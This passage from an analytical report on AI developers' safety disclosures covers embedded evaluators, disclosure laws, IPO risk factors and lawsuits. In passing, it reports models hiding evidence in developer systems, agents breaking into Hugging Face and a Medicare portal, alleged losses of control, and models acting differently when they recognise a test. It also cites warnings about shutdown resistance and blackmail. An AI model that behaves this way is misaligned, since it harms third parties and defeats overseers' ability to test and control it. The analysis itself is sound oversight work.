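| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks studying OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can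 ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right on this point. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and chose credible organisations.

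Most of the results are still to come. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so they can't end before mid-January. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced its four-month project on 16 November, so that can't end before mid-March. An investor can give OpenAI some credit for admitting outsiders, but can't yet know what they will find.

### Can invited evaluators be independent?

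Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR and Apollo are at these companies only by invitation. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who comes to its offices, to screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It published unflattering results about Sol in June and about the Hugging Face break-in in August, and OpenAI still chose it in November. It also has enough money from elsewhere to survive losing a developer's goodwill, but it can't replace access to the developer's models. An evaluator that wants access again next year has a reason to phrase its findings gently, and readers can't see anything it leaves out.

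Employees who talk to evaluators can also come under pressure. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Evaluators depend on staff to point out what they have missed, and one of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

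More time would solve some of these problems. Six days limited what three investigators could do, while six Apollo researchers working for four months can rerun tests, follow up odd results and study several stages of training. But extra time doesn't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour.

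Examining what models do in real work is the best available check, because it should be harder for a model to fool than a staged test. Apollo will look for attempts by OpenAI's models to subvert the company's controls, both in internal use and in tests, and will check whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable. This still depends on OpenAI keeping complete logs and handing them over. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

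### What stays out of public view

Evaluators with private access have found a message board shared by hundreds of agents, a model's attempts to hide evidence inside its developer's systems, and passages missing from a published risk report. These could not have shown up in scorecards alone, which mostly record what companies promised or how released models did on tests.

Much of the rest will stay private, at least at OpenAI. Transluce must give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but can't publish anything about models used only inside the company, where the Hugging Face trouble began. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

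Evaluators can share some findings while keeping others confidential. Under the proposal for independent verification organisations, the company and a supervising body would receive the full findings, while a business customer would learn how a model performs in the customer's own setting without seeing the developer's trade secrets. The same rule would apply to evaluations for insurers.

For now, investors can check the coming reports for what the developer refused. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo can also report if OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said. If a developer refuses many such requests, investors will at least know which questions it chose not to answer.

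## What laws and share offerings make developers disclose

Embedded evaluators work at a developer's invitation, but the law requires some disclosure. New AI safety laws require developers to tell the public, or at least the government, about dangers to people. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to tell investors what could reduce the shares' value. The same accident can matter under both, but a developer may have to report it under only one.

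### What developers owe the public

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but their main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU AI Act's rules on models with "systemic risk" start at a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

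| Law | Who it covers | What they must publish or report | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send the state incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Since January 2026; incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
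| New York RAISE Act | Developers on the same scale with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents to the state | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Publish a summary of training data; give the EU's AI Office risk assessments and incident reports | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

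Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor could find out whether a developer follows its framework, which nobody can learn from the framework alone.

SB 53 should make it harder for developers to weaken a promise quietly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind and xAI made their unexplained changes in 2025, before the law took effect. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

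Investors won't see much of what developers report under these laws. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Under the EU Code, developers send the full report on a model to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. The laws may still make developers safer, since officials can act on the reports, but investors can't use confidential reports to judge a company's shares.

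### What developers owe investors

The prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must include all material information, meaning anything important enough for a reasonable investor to take into account. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when an event may never happen, its materiality depends on how likely the event is and how large its effect would be.

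An unlikely catastrophe belongs in a prospectus because its expected loss can be large. If a developer worth $1.1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, has a 1 percent chance of an accident that would halve its value, the expected loss is 0.01 × $550 billion = $5.5 billion. That is 110 times the $50 million expected loss from an even chance of a $100 million fine. Both probabilities are invented for illustration.

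Companies list such dangers as risk factors partly to protect themselves. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* explains that a company is harder to sue when a danger occurs if it had warned investors about it. Even an honest mistake in a prospectus can be expensive, because buyers can sue over a false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

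A developer that follows its lawyers' advice will end up with a prospectus that has pages of dangers and hardly any measurable claims about safety. A warning such as "Our models could resist being shut down" carries little legal risk and may help in court later. "We care deeply about safety" is so vague that a judge would probably dismiss a lawsuit over it. "Our safeguards block 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons" would be the most informative for investors, but the company could be sued if the true figure turned out to be 90 percent. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is only partly safer, since buyers can still sue if the company left out facts that undermined the belief.

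A warning can also mislead if a company describes something as only a possibility when it has already happened. Careful drafters therefore disclose past incidents in the same sentence as the warning.

In 1995 Congress gave companies some legal protection for forecasts, plans and other forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings. The protection excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so neither Anthropic nor SpaceX could rely on it for its prospectus. Courts have separately held that specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading, even in an initial public offering. Without the statutory protection, a company going public has even more reason to write long warnings and avoid promising results.

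The right to sue over a misleading prospectus has limited value for many shareholders. Damages are calculated from the price the buyer paid, up to the offer price. Someone who paid $111.50 for an Anthropic share when trading opened, and later sold it for $70, could claim no more than $13, the drop from the $83 offer price. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering. That could be difficult because employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal, and buyers on the exchange can't easily tell those shares from the new ones.

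### Most companies' AI warnings say little

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) credit the threat of lawsuits with making US annual reports generally reliable, but they found that many companies' warnings about AI were generic. They searched more than 30,000 reports for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that named AI as a risk rose from 4 percent in reports for 2020 to 43 percent in reports for 2024, when they averaged 2.7 sentences on it. About a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business.

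Jaworski and Sutton (2026, *The AI Risk Observatory*) tried to measure how informative such warnings are. They collected 9,821 annual reports that UK-listed companies published from 2020 to early 2026, and had an AI model classify every passage about AI. A passage counted as substantive only if it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. One example is a company setting aside £5 million to make three high-risk AI systems comply with the EU AI Act by a stated date. A statement that AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations" was rated only moderate, because it names a subject but gives no detail.

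In 2025, 643 of 1,561 reports (41.2 percent) mentioned AI as a risk. Only 67 reports (4.3 percent of the total) discussed the risk substantively. Most of the others that mentioned it did so with moderate substance.

The 4.3 percent figure is probably a little low. Jaworski and Sutton rated each report by the most common quality of its passages, so one good paragraph among several vague ones didn't count. When they checked their classifier against passages labelled by a person, about 18 percent of those it had marked as AI risk were something else. But errors on that scale can't explain a tenfold gap.

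Jaworski and Sutton found only four reports in the collection that described harm an AI system had already caused. They think companies mostly record such incidents elsewhere, such as in court papers and regulatory files. Annual reports are therefore a poor place to look for a developer's accidents, even if they are a reasonable guide to which risks boards have started to worry about.

Jaworski and Sutton can't tell whether companies are vague because they fear lawsuits, because their boards know little about AI, or because they mainly want to show regulators that they are aware of the subject. Rules seem to affect at least whether a company mentions the risk. On AIM, the London Stock Exchange's lightly regulated market for smaller companies, 6.4 percent of reports mentioned it, compared with 57.8 percent on the main market. Company size could explain much of that difference, since large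 companies have more lawyers and use more AI. New rules may also not make disclosures more useful. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, American companies wrote more about hacking after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved.

### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk

Most companies in these studies use AI without building it. A developer's own prospectus should be more informative, and Anthropic's is certainly longer.

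Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026. Reporters saw a version in September, and the company filed publicly on 26 October, 24 days before its shares began trading. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts the length of that section at 69,800 words.

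Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warns that models could resist shutdown, blackmail people to keep themselves running, or break into other organisations' systems against a user's wishes. It also warns that a model that helps build its successor could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and that new models might arrive faster than the company can test them.

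The warnings about Anthropic's own safeguards may be more useful to an investor, because they concern what the company can and can't do. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee it will correctly judge which abilities to restrict, and that its filters could be evaded, out of date or switched off by accident. Its identity checks on customers vary with how they access the model. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic also admitted in the September draft that models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". METR raised the same problem about OpenAI's models, and the problem applies to most test results in a scorecard.

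Anthropic links several of these dangers to financial costs. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that if the company discovers a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, it may have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious accident with any developer's frontier model could bring public anger and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. If that is right, an investor who buys shares in the developer with the best safety grade is still exposed to the risk of an accident at xAI or OpenAI.

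Anthropic concedes that it may not be able to insure its liability for harm its models cause. It says that a catastrophic AI accident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. Without such insurance, shareholders would bear losses that insurers absorb in most businesses, up to the value of their shares, and victims would bear the rest.

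### What critics found missing

Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains that Anthropic covers AI's risks to its shareholders in its prospectus but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills because of it. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would set out, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

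This isn't really a fault in the prospectus, because securities law requires companies to disclose harm to others only if it could also hurt the company. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort more than results. In Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, Blaine Townsend of the asset manager Bailard similarly wants the whole industry to go beyond risk factors written to limit liability and account for its environmental and social externalities.

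Other critics think Anthropic played down the largest danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem. He also points out that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic says it will lose to competitors if it fails. Anthropic therefore warns investors about what could happen if it pursues this plan and if it doesn't. Both warnings may be accurate, but investors can't tell from them how much risk the company will accept to stay ahead.

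A figure for safety spending would help to answer that, but Hindustan Times found none in the September draft. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said such work competes with computing power and staff for funds. Outside the draft, the company had disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. One week is little evidence and can't show a trend, but investors could track this kind of figure from quarter to quarter.

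When the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised "unequivocally" that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The two statements are consistent if Amodei meant only that Anthropic won't release a model it considers unsafe. Investors should still give more weight to the prospectus, because to win a lawsuit over a public speech, shareholders would generally have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them.

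### SpaceX's shorter list

SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted far fewer pages to risk factors than Anthropic did. The contents page of SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) lists them from page 26 to page 64, about 38 pages, which also cover rockets and satellites. Hindustan Times puts the whole document at 277 pages, so risk factors make up 14 percent of it, half of Anthropic's share.

The best-documented warnings about xAI concern harm that had already happened. SpaceX disclosed that authorities around the world were investigating the use of AI to create and spread harmful content, including allegations that its products had produced sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. It warned that it could lose access to some markets as a result, "which has occurred in the past". CNA reports that one group of researchers estimated that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced about 3 million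 sexualised images. xAI announced new restrictions in January 2026, but journalists could still get Grok to produce such images in April.

SpaceX also acknowledged that some of the risk comes from how it designed its products. It sells Grok with a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and told investors that these modes carry a heightened risk of explicit images, misinformation and action by regulators. This disclosure is more useful than most risk factors because SpaceX named a product and a choice that management could reverse, so investors can check later whether management reversed it.

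SpaceX is building huge data centres, but Raimonde found no mention of climate change in its original filing. The company added water scarcity as a risk only in an amendment. Anthropic discussed the climate, water use and the possibility that some investors would avoid its shares over environmental or social concerns.

Ranking the two companies by the length of their warnings would reverse their order in the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic has the highest grade and xAI has an F. A long list of risks can reflect greater danger, more candour or more cautious lawyers. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The more informative parts are admissions of past incidents, named products and limits on what the company can test.

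OpenAI's warnings aren't available for comparison because the draft it filed in June is confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and Sam Altman has signalled that the company won't go public while safety risks are mounting.

### Twelve weeks from event to disclosure

A prospectus describes possible risks, but outsiders may have to wait to hear about actual incidents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

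Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, it took 44 to 74 days to discover what its agent had done and then 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Legal deadlines usually run from discovery, so they can shorten only the second period. Shortening the first would require better monitoring.

New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report in August or in the first days of September. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day limit only if it had discovered the access on or after 26 August. But New York's RAISE Act wasn't in force yet, and California's SB 53 might not have applied. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents to cover deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that enters a government website without hurting anyone could easily fall outside that definition. Even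 if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have reported to California's emergency services office, and the public might not have learned of the incident.

Securities law might not have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner, even if the company had been listed. American companies must announce a material hacking incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but that rule was written for attacks on a company's own systems, so a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's could argue that it doesn't apply. Companies have no general duty to announce bad news immediately, so OpenAI might have waited for its next quarterly report. For an event discovered in August, that report would normally come out by mid-November, about two months after OpenAI told the government.

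## How lawsuits and investigations affect what becomes known

A developer decides what to put in a system card, and largely what to put in a prospectus. In a lawsuit or government investigation, an opponent asks the questions, and a court can penalise the developer for refusing to answer. But a company that expects to be sued has reasons to write less down and to restrict who sees what it does write.

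Most of what becomes public this way is allegation. This is how the main cases appeared to stand in early December 2026:

| Case | Main claim | Status | What a court has found about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI (2025) | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life | No verdict found | Nothing |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies and Google (2024) | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settled in January 2026 | Nothing |
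| Musk v. OpenAI (2024) | OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose | Dismissed in May 2026; Musk said he would appeal | Nothing, because Musk sued too late |
| California v. OpenAI (2026) | OpenAI misled and endangered the public | Filed on 16 November | Nothing |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | None published | No outcome found | Not a court case |

### What plaintiffs know before they start

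A complaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's claims, is usually public from the start, before anyone has tested whether the claims are true.

People who sue over chatbots often start with unusually good evidence, because the user's account holds a copy of every conversation. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes what the GPT-4o model wrote to a man on the day he attempted suicide. Adam Raine's parents also relied on chat logs. OpenAI denies responsibility for their son's death and blames his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

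A chat log is good evidence of what a model told one person, but it doesn't show how often the model gives others similar answers, or whether the developer knew. Plaintiffs have used OpenAI's own publications to argue that it knew. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to compare successive versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, and alleged that the company had loosened its rules on suicide.

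The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, also cite OpenAI's Model Spec, but to make a different argument. They allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her medication and that this led to her death. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the Model Spec doesn't let users override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI could have made medication advice equally off-limits. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the article appeared.

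In a complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General claims direct knowledge only of what OpenAI said in public. The state makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the allegation but can't yet prove it. The same distinction matters when using any complaint to judge a developer.

### What regulators can demand

After the Hugging Face break-in, state officials could ask for records that customers and scorecard staff can't obtain. In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general requested everything OpenAI had on earlier intrusions by its agents, and any notes its models had left for future versions of themselves. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. He defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any unauthorised access by an OpenAI model that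 month, so OpenAI couldn't comply by discussing Hugging Face alone. His office is investigating whether the company broke consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

California went furthest, suing OpenAI 48 days after serving a subpoena that the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) dates to 29 September. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

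The figure is hard to interpret. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that it doesn't represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state doesn't define a loss of control in its summary of the admission, so a minor breach of a test's rules might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. No comparable count exists for other developers, although Anthropic and Meta have said their systems hacked into places without permission. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

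California still doesn't have most of what it asked for. It complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. It told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the state (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A judge can now order OpenAI to produce more.

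The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has revealed much less. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an inquiry covering several developers. The FTC must generally keep confidential the information it compels companies to provide. It can publish general reports, but these can take years. It demanded information on data practices from nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In September 2025 it sent similar demands about companion chatbots to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. At the earlier pace, it would report on these in mid-2029.

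### What came out under oath

During discovery in a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. In Musk v. OpenAI, discovery produced evidence about OpenAI's internal safety reviews that outsiders could not have learned from its safety framework.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Futurism, *Under Oath*). Two former directors and an employee also described raising concerns about safety processes (Courthouse News).

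Murati risked a perjury charge if she lied, which makes her account more reliable than an anonymous quotation. But she now runs a competing AI company, and her broader complaint was about Altman's honesty. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she objected to him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Her testimony is evidence that at least one executive believed the review process could be bypassed, but it doesn't establish how often that happened or whether the model was dangerous.

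The court didn't resolve any of this. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) quotes Musk's promise to appeal. The article also describes an appeal already under way, but that one is in a separate case about trade secrets.

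The evidence was useful to others even though Musk lost. During the trial, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition cited it in a letter asking California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). For investors, the evidence is historical, because Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and her first-hand knowledge was at least a year and a half old when the public heard it.

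### What shareholders could find out

There was no known shareholder suit over a frontier developer's safety claims as of early December 2026. Such a suit might reveal little at first, because the 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts also normally pauses discovery in federal securities cases until a judge decides the claim is strong enough to proceed. Shareholders therefore usually need good evidence of deception before they can demand the company's internal documents.

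Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, also lets shareholders with a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing ask to inspect certain corporate records without first suing over the wrongdoing. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Boeing's shareholders used this right to obtain more than 630,000 pages. They then sued, alleging that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

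Anthropic's shareholders could probably get far less. In 2025 Delaware limited most shareholder inspections of company records to formal documents, such as board minutes and papers prepared for directors. These could show whether the board discussed an accident and what management told it, but they are unlikely to include messages between engineers.

### How evidence stays private

When a demand for documents succeeds, the company usually hands them over under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see them and for what purpose. Journalists and investors therefore mostly see what the parties attach to public filings or show at trial.

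In Raine v. OpenAI, for example, the parents quoted their son's conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint. OpenAI replied that the excerpts needed more context and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, citing the sensitivity of the material. Sealing is a reasonable way to treat a dead teenager's private messages, but outsiders can't judge whether the excerpts were misleading without seeing the transcripts.

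A settlement can stop any more information from coming out. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot start-up, and Google, which has close ties to it, after her son's death. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead, which could have led to a public trial. The companies settled with her and several other families in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. By then the public had read her allegations and parts of her son's conversations, but there was no trial at which witnesses could be questioned about how the companies had tested the product.

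Attorney-client privilege also keeps evidence hidden by protecting confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. If engineers find that a model helps with biological weapons, they can't hide the finding by emailing it to a lawyer. A company has a better chance of protecting a report that it commissions because it expects a lawsuit, but a court may still order the company to hand it over. In 2020, a federal court made Capital One give plaintiffs an outside firm's report on a data breach, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons.

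Companies can keep information out of lawsuits by not writing it down. Anton Valukas, the lawyer General Motors hired to investigate its faulty ignition switches, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any.

The same scandal also shows what discovery can uncover. The parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a crash in 2010, sued GM. Their engineer found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number, and their lawyer confronted a GM engineer about the change under oath. The Meltons accepted a confidential settlement in September 2013, but GM didn't begin its recall until February 2014. For about five months, GM and the family's legal team knew much more about the defect than drivers did.

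### Would a careful lawyer publish a bad test result?

Publishing a bad result gives future plaintiffs a head start. It also helps them prove that the company knew about the danger, which can increase damages. Hiding it is risky too, because discovery may bring it out later and a jury may then see a cover-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

- A lawsuit costs the developer $100 million, and there is a 10 percent chance of one.
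- Publishing the result raises that chance to 15 percent.
- If the developer hides the result and someone sues, there is an 80 percent chance that the plaintiffs find it, which doubles the cost.
- If the developer never ran the test, plaintiffs accuse it of negligence for that, which adds $10 million.

The expected costs are then:

- publish: 0.15 × 100 = $15 million
- hide: 0.10 × (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100) = $18 million
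- never test: 0.10 × 110 = $11 million

A lawyer looking only at these numbers would rank not testing first, testing and publishing second, and testing and hiding the results last. But if testing helps the developer prevent accidents, and skipping it raises the chance of a lawsuit above about 13.6 percent (15 ÷ 110), testing and publishing is the cheapest choice. A company's lawyers may overlook this benefit, because a new document is easier to notice than an accident that didn't happen.

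OpenAI's recent cases would give its lawyers reasons to fear both publishing safety findings and withholding them. In its complaint, California draws on the company's own reports, including OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, and accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of its failures. But the state's deception claim rests on OpenAI's assurances that its testing environments were secure and closely monitored, so a sensible lawyer would worry more about promises the company can't keep than about bad results it reports honestly.

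### What OpenAI published after the Raines sued

OpenAI disclosed more about suicide after the Raines sued it in August 2025, which is evidence against the idea that lawsuits make developers secretive. Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15 percent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also added to its GPT-5 system card and made emotional reliance on the chatbot part of its standard safety testing.

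OpenAI even published that the version of GPT-5 it was replacing had behaved as intended only 77 percent of the time in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 91 percent for the new version. Plaintiffs can use the 77 percent figure. But OpenAI released it together with the improvement, so this is weak evidence that the company would publish a failure it hadn't fixed.

One company's response to one lawsuit can't show whether lawsuits make developers more secretive, especially as outsiders can't tell how much it left out. Other evidence also suggests that lawsuits aren't the main reason for secrecy. Mistral's score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by more than twice as many points as OpenAI's, although Mistral apparently faced no comparable number of injury claims. Competition and the work of preparing disclosures are at least equally plausible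 explanations.

### What hospitals and airlines have tried

Doctors have to decide whether to admit mistakes to patients who might sue. Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2006), in *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients*, surveyed 2,637 doctors in the two countries, which have very different malpractice systems. Ninety-eight percent supported disclosing serious errors, and those who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive. Attitudes were broadly similar in both countries, though Canadian doctors, who face fewer lawsuits, were somewhat more in favour of disclosure.

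Supporting disclosure in principle doesn't guarantee frankness. In a companion study using hypothetical cases, more than half of the doctors chose wording that mentioned the harm but not the error. Readers of corporate incident reports should watch for similar wording.

Admitting errors may not lead to more claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, about 36 percent. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. AI developers also can't count on the same goodwill as hospitals, because the victims of a cyberattack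 have no relationship with the developer like the one patients have with their doctors.

Some industries protect the report instead of relying on the reporter's courage:

- American hospitals can send error reports to approved patient safety organisations. A 2005 law keeps the reports out of most lawsuits, but patients can still use their medical records.
- Pilots can report unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, they can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.
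- American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, so companies have less reason to leave a fault unfixed.

California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the last protection doesn't cover strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The Raines and other families are making such claims in California. A developer there that fixes its chatbot may therefore help plaintiffs show that the earlier version was defective.

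Developers could report near-misses through a system like the one for pilots and still be liable for actual harm. Investors wouldn't see individual reports, but the system's operator could publish totals for each type of failure.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal problems before anyone is hurt or sues, but agreements with their employer can discourage them from speaking. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken anyone's equity, and released most former employees from the terms. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said it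 wouldn't enforce them. Before these disclosures, outsiders couldn't tell whether former staff were quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

California's SB 53 now forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. It doesn't protect them if they go to the press. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

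The law may not remove employees' fear of speaking up either. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, and the dispute over this autumn's dismissals is partly about whether staff are allowed to talk freely to outside evaluators.

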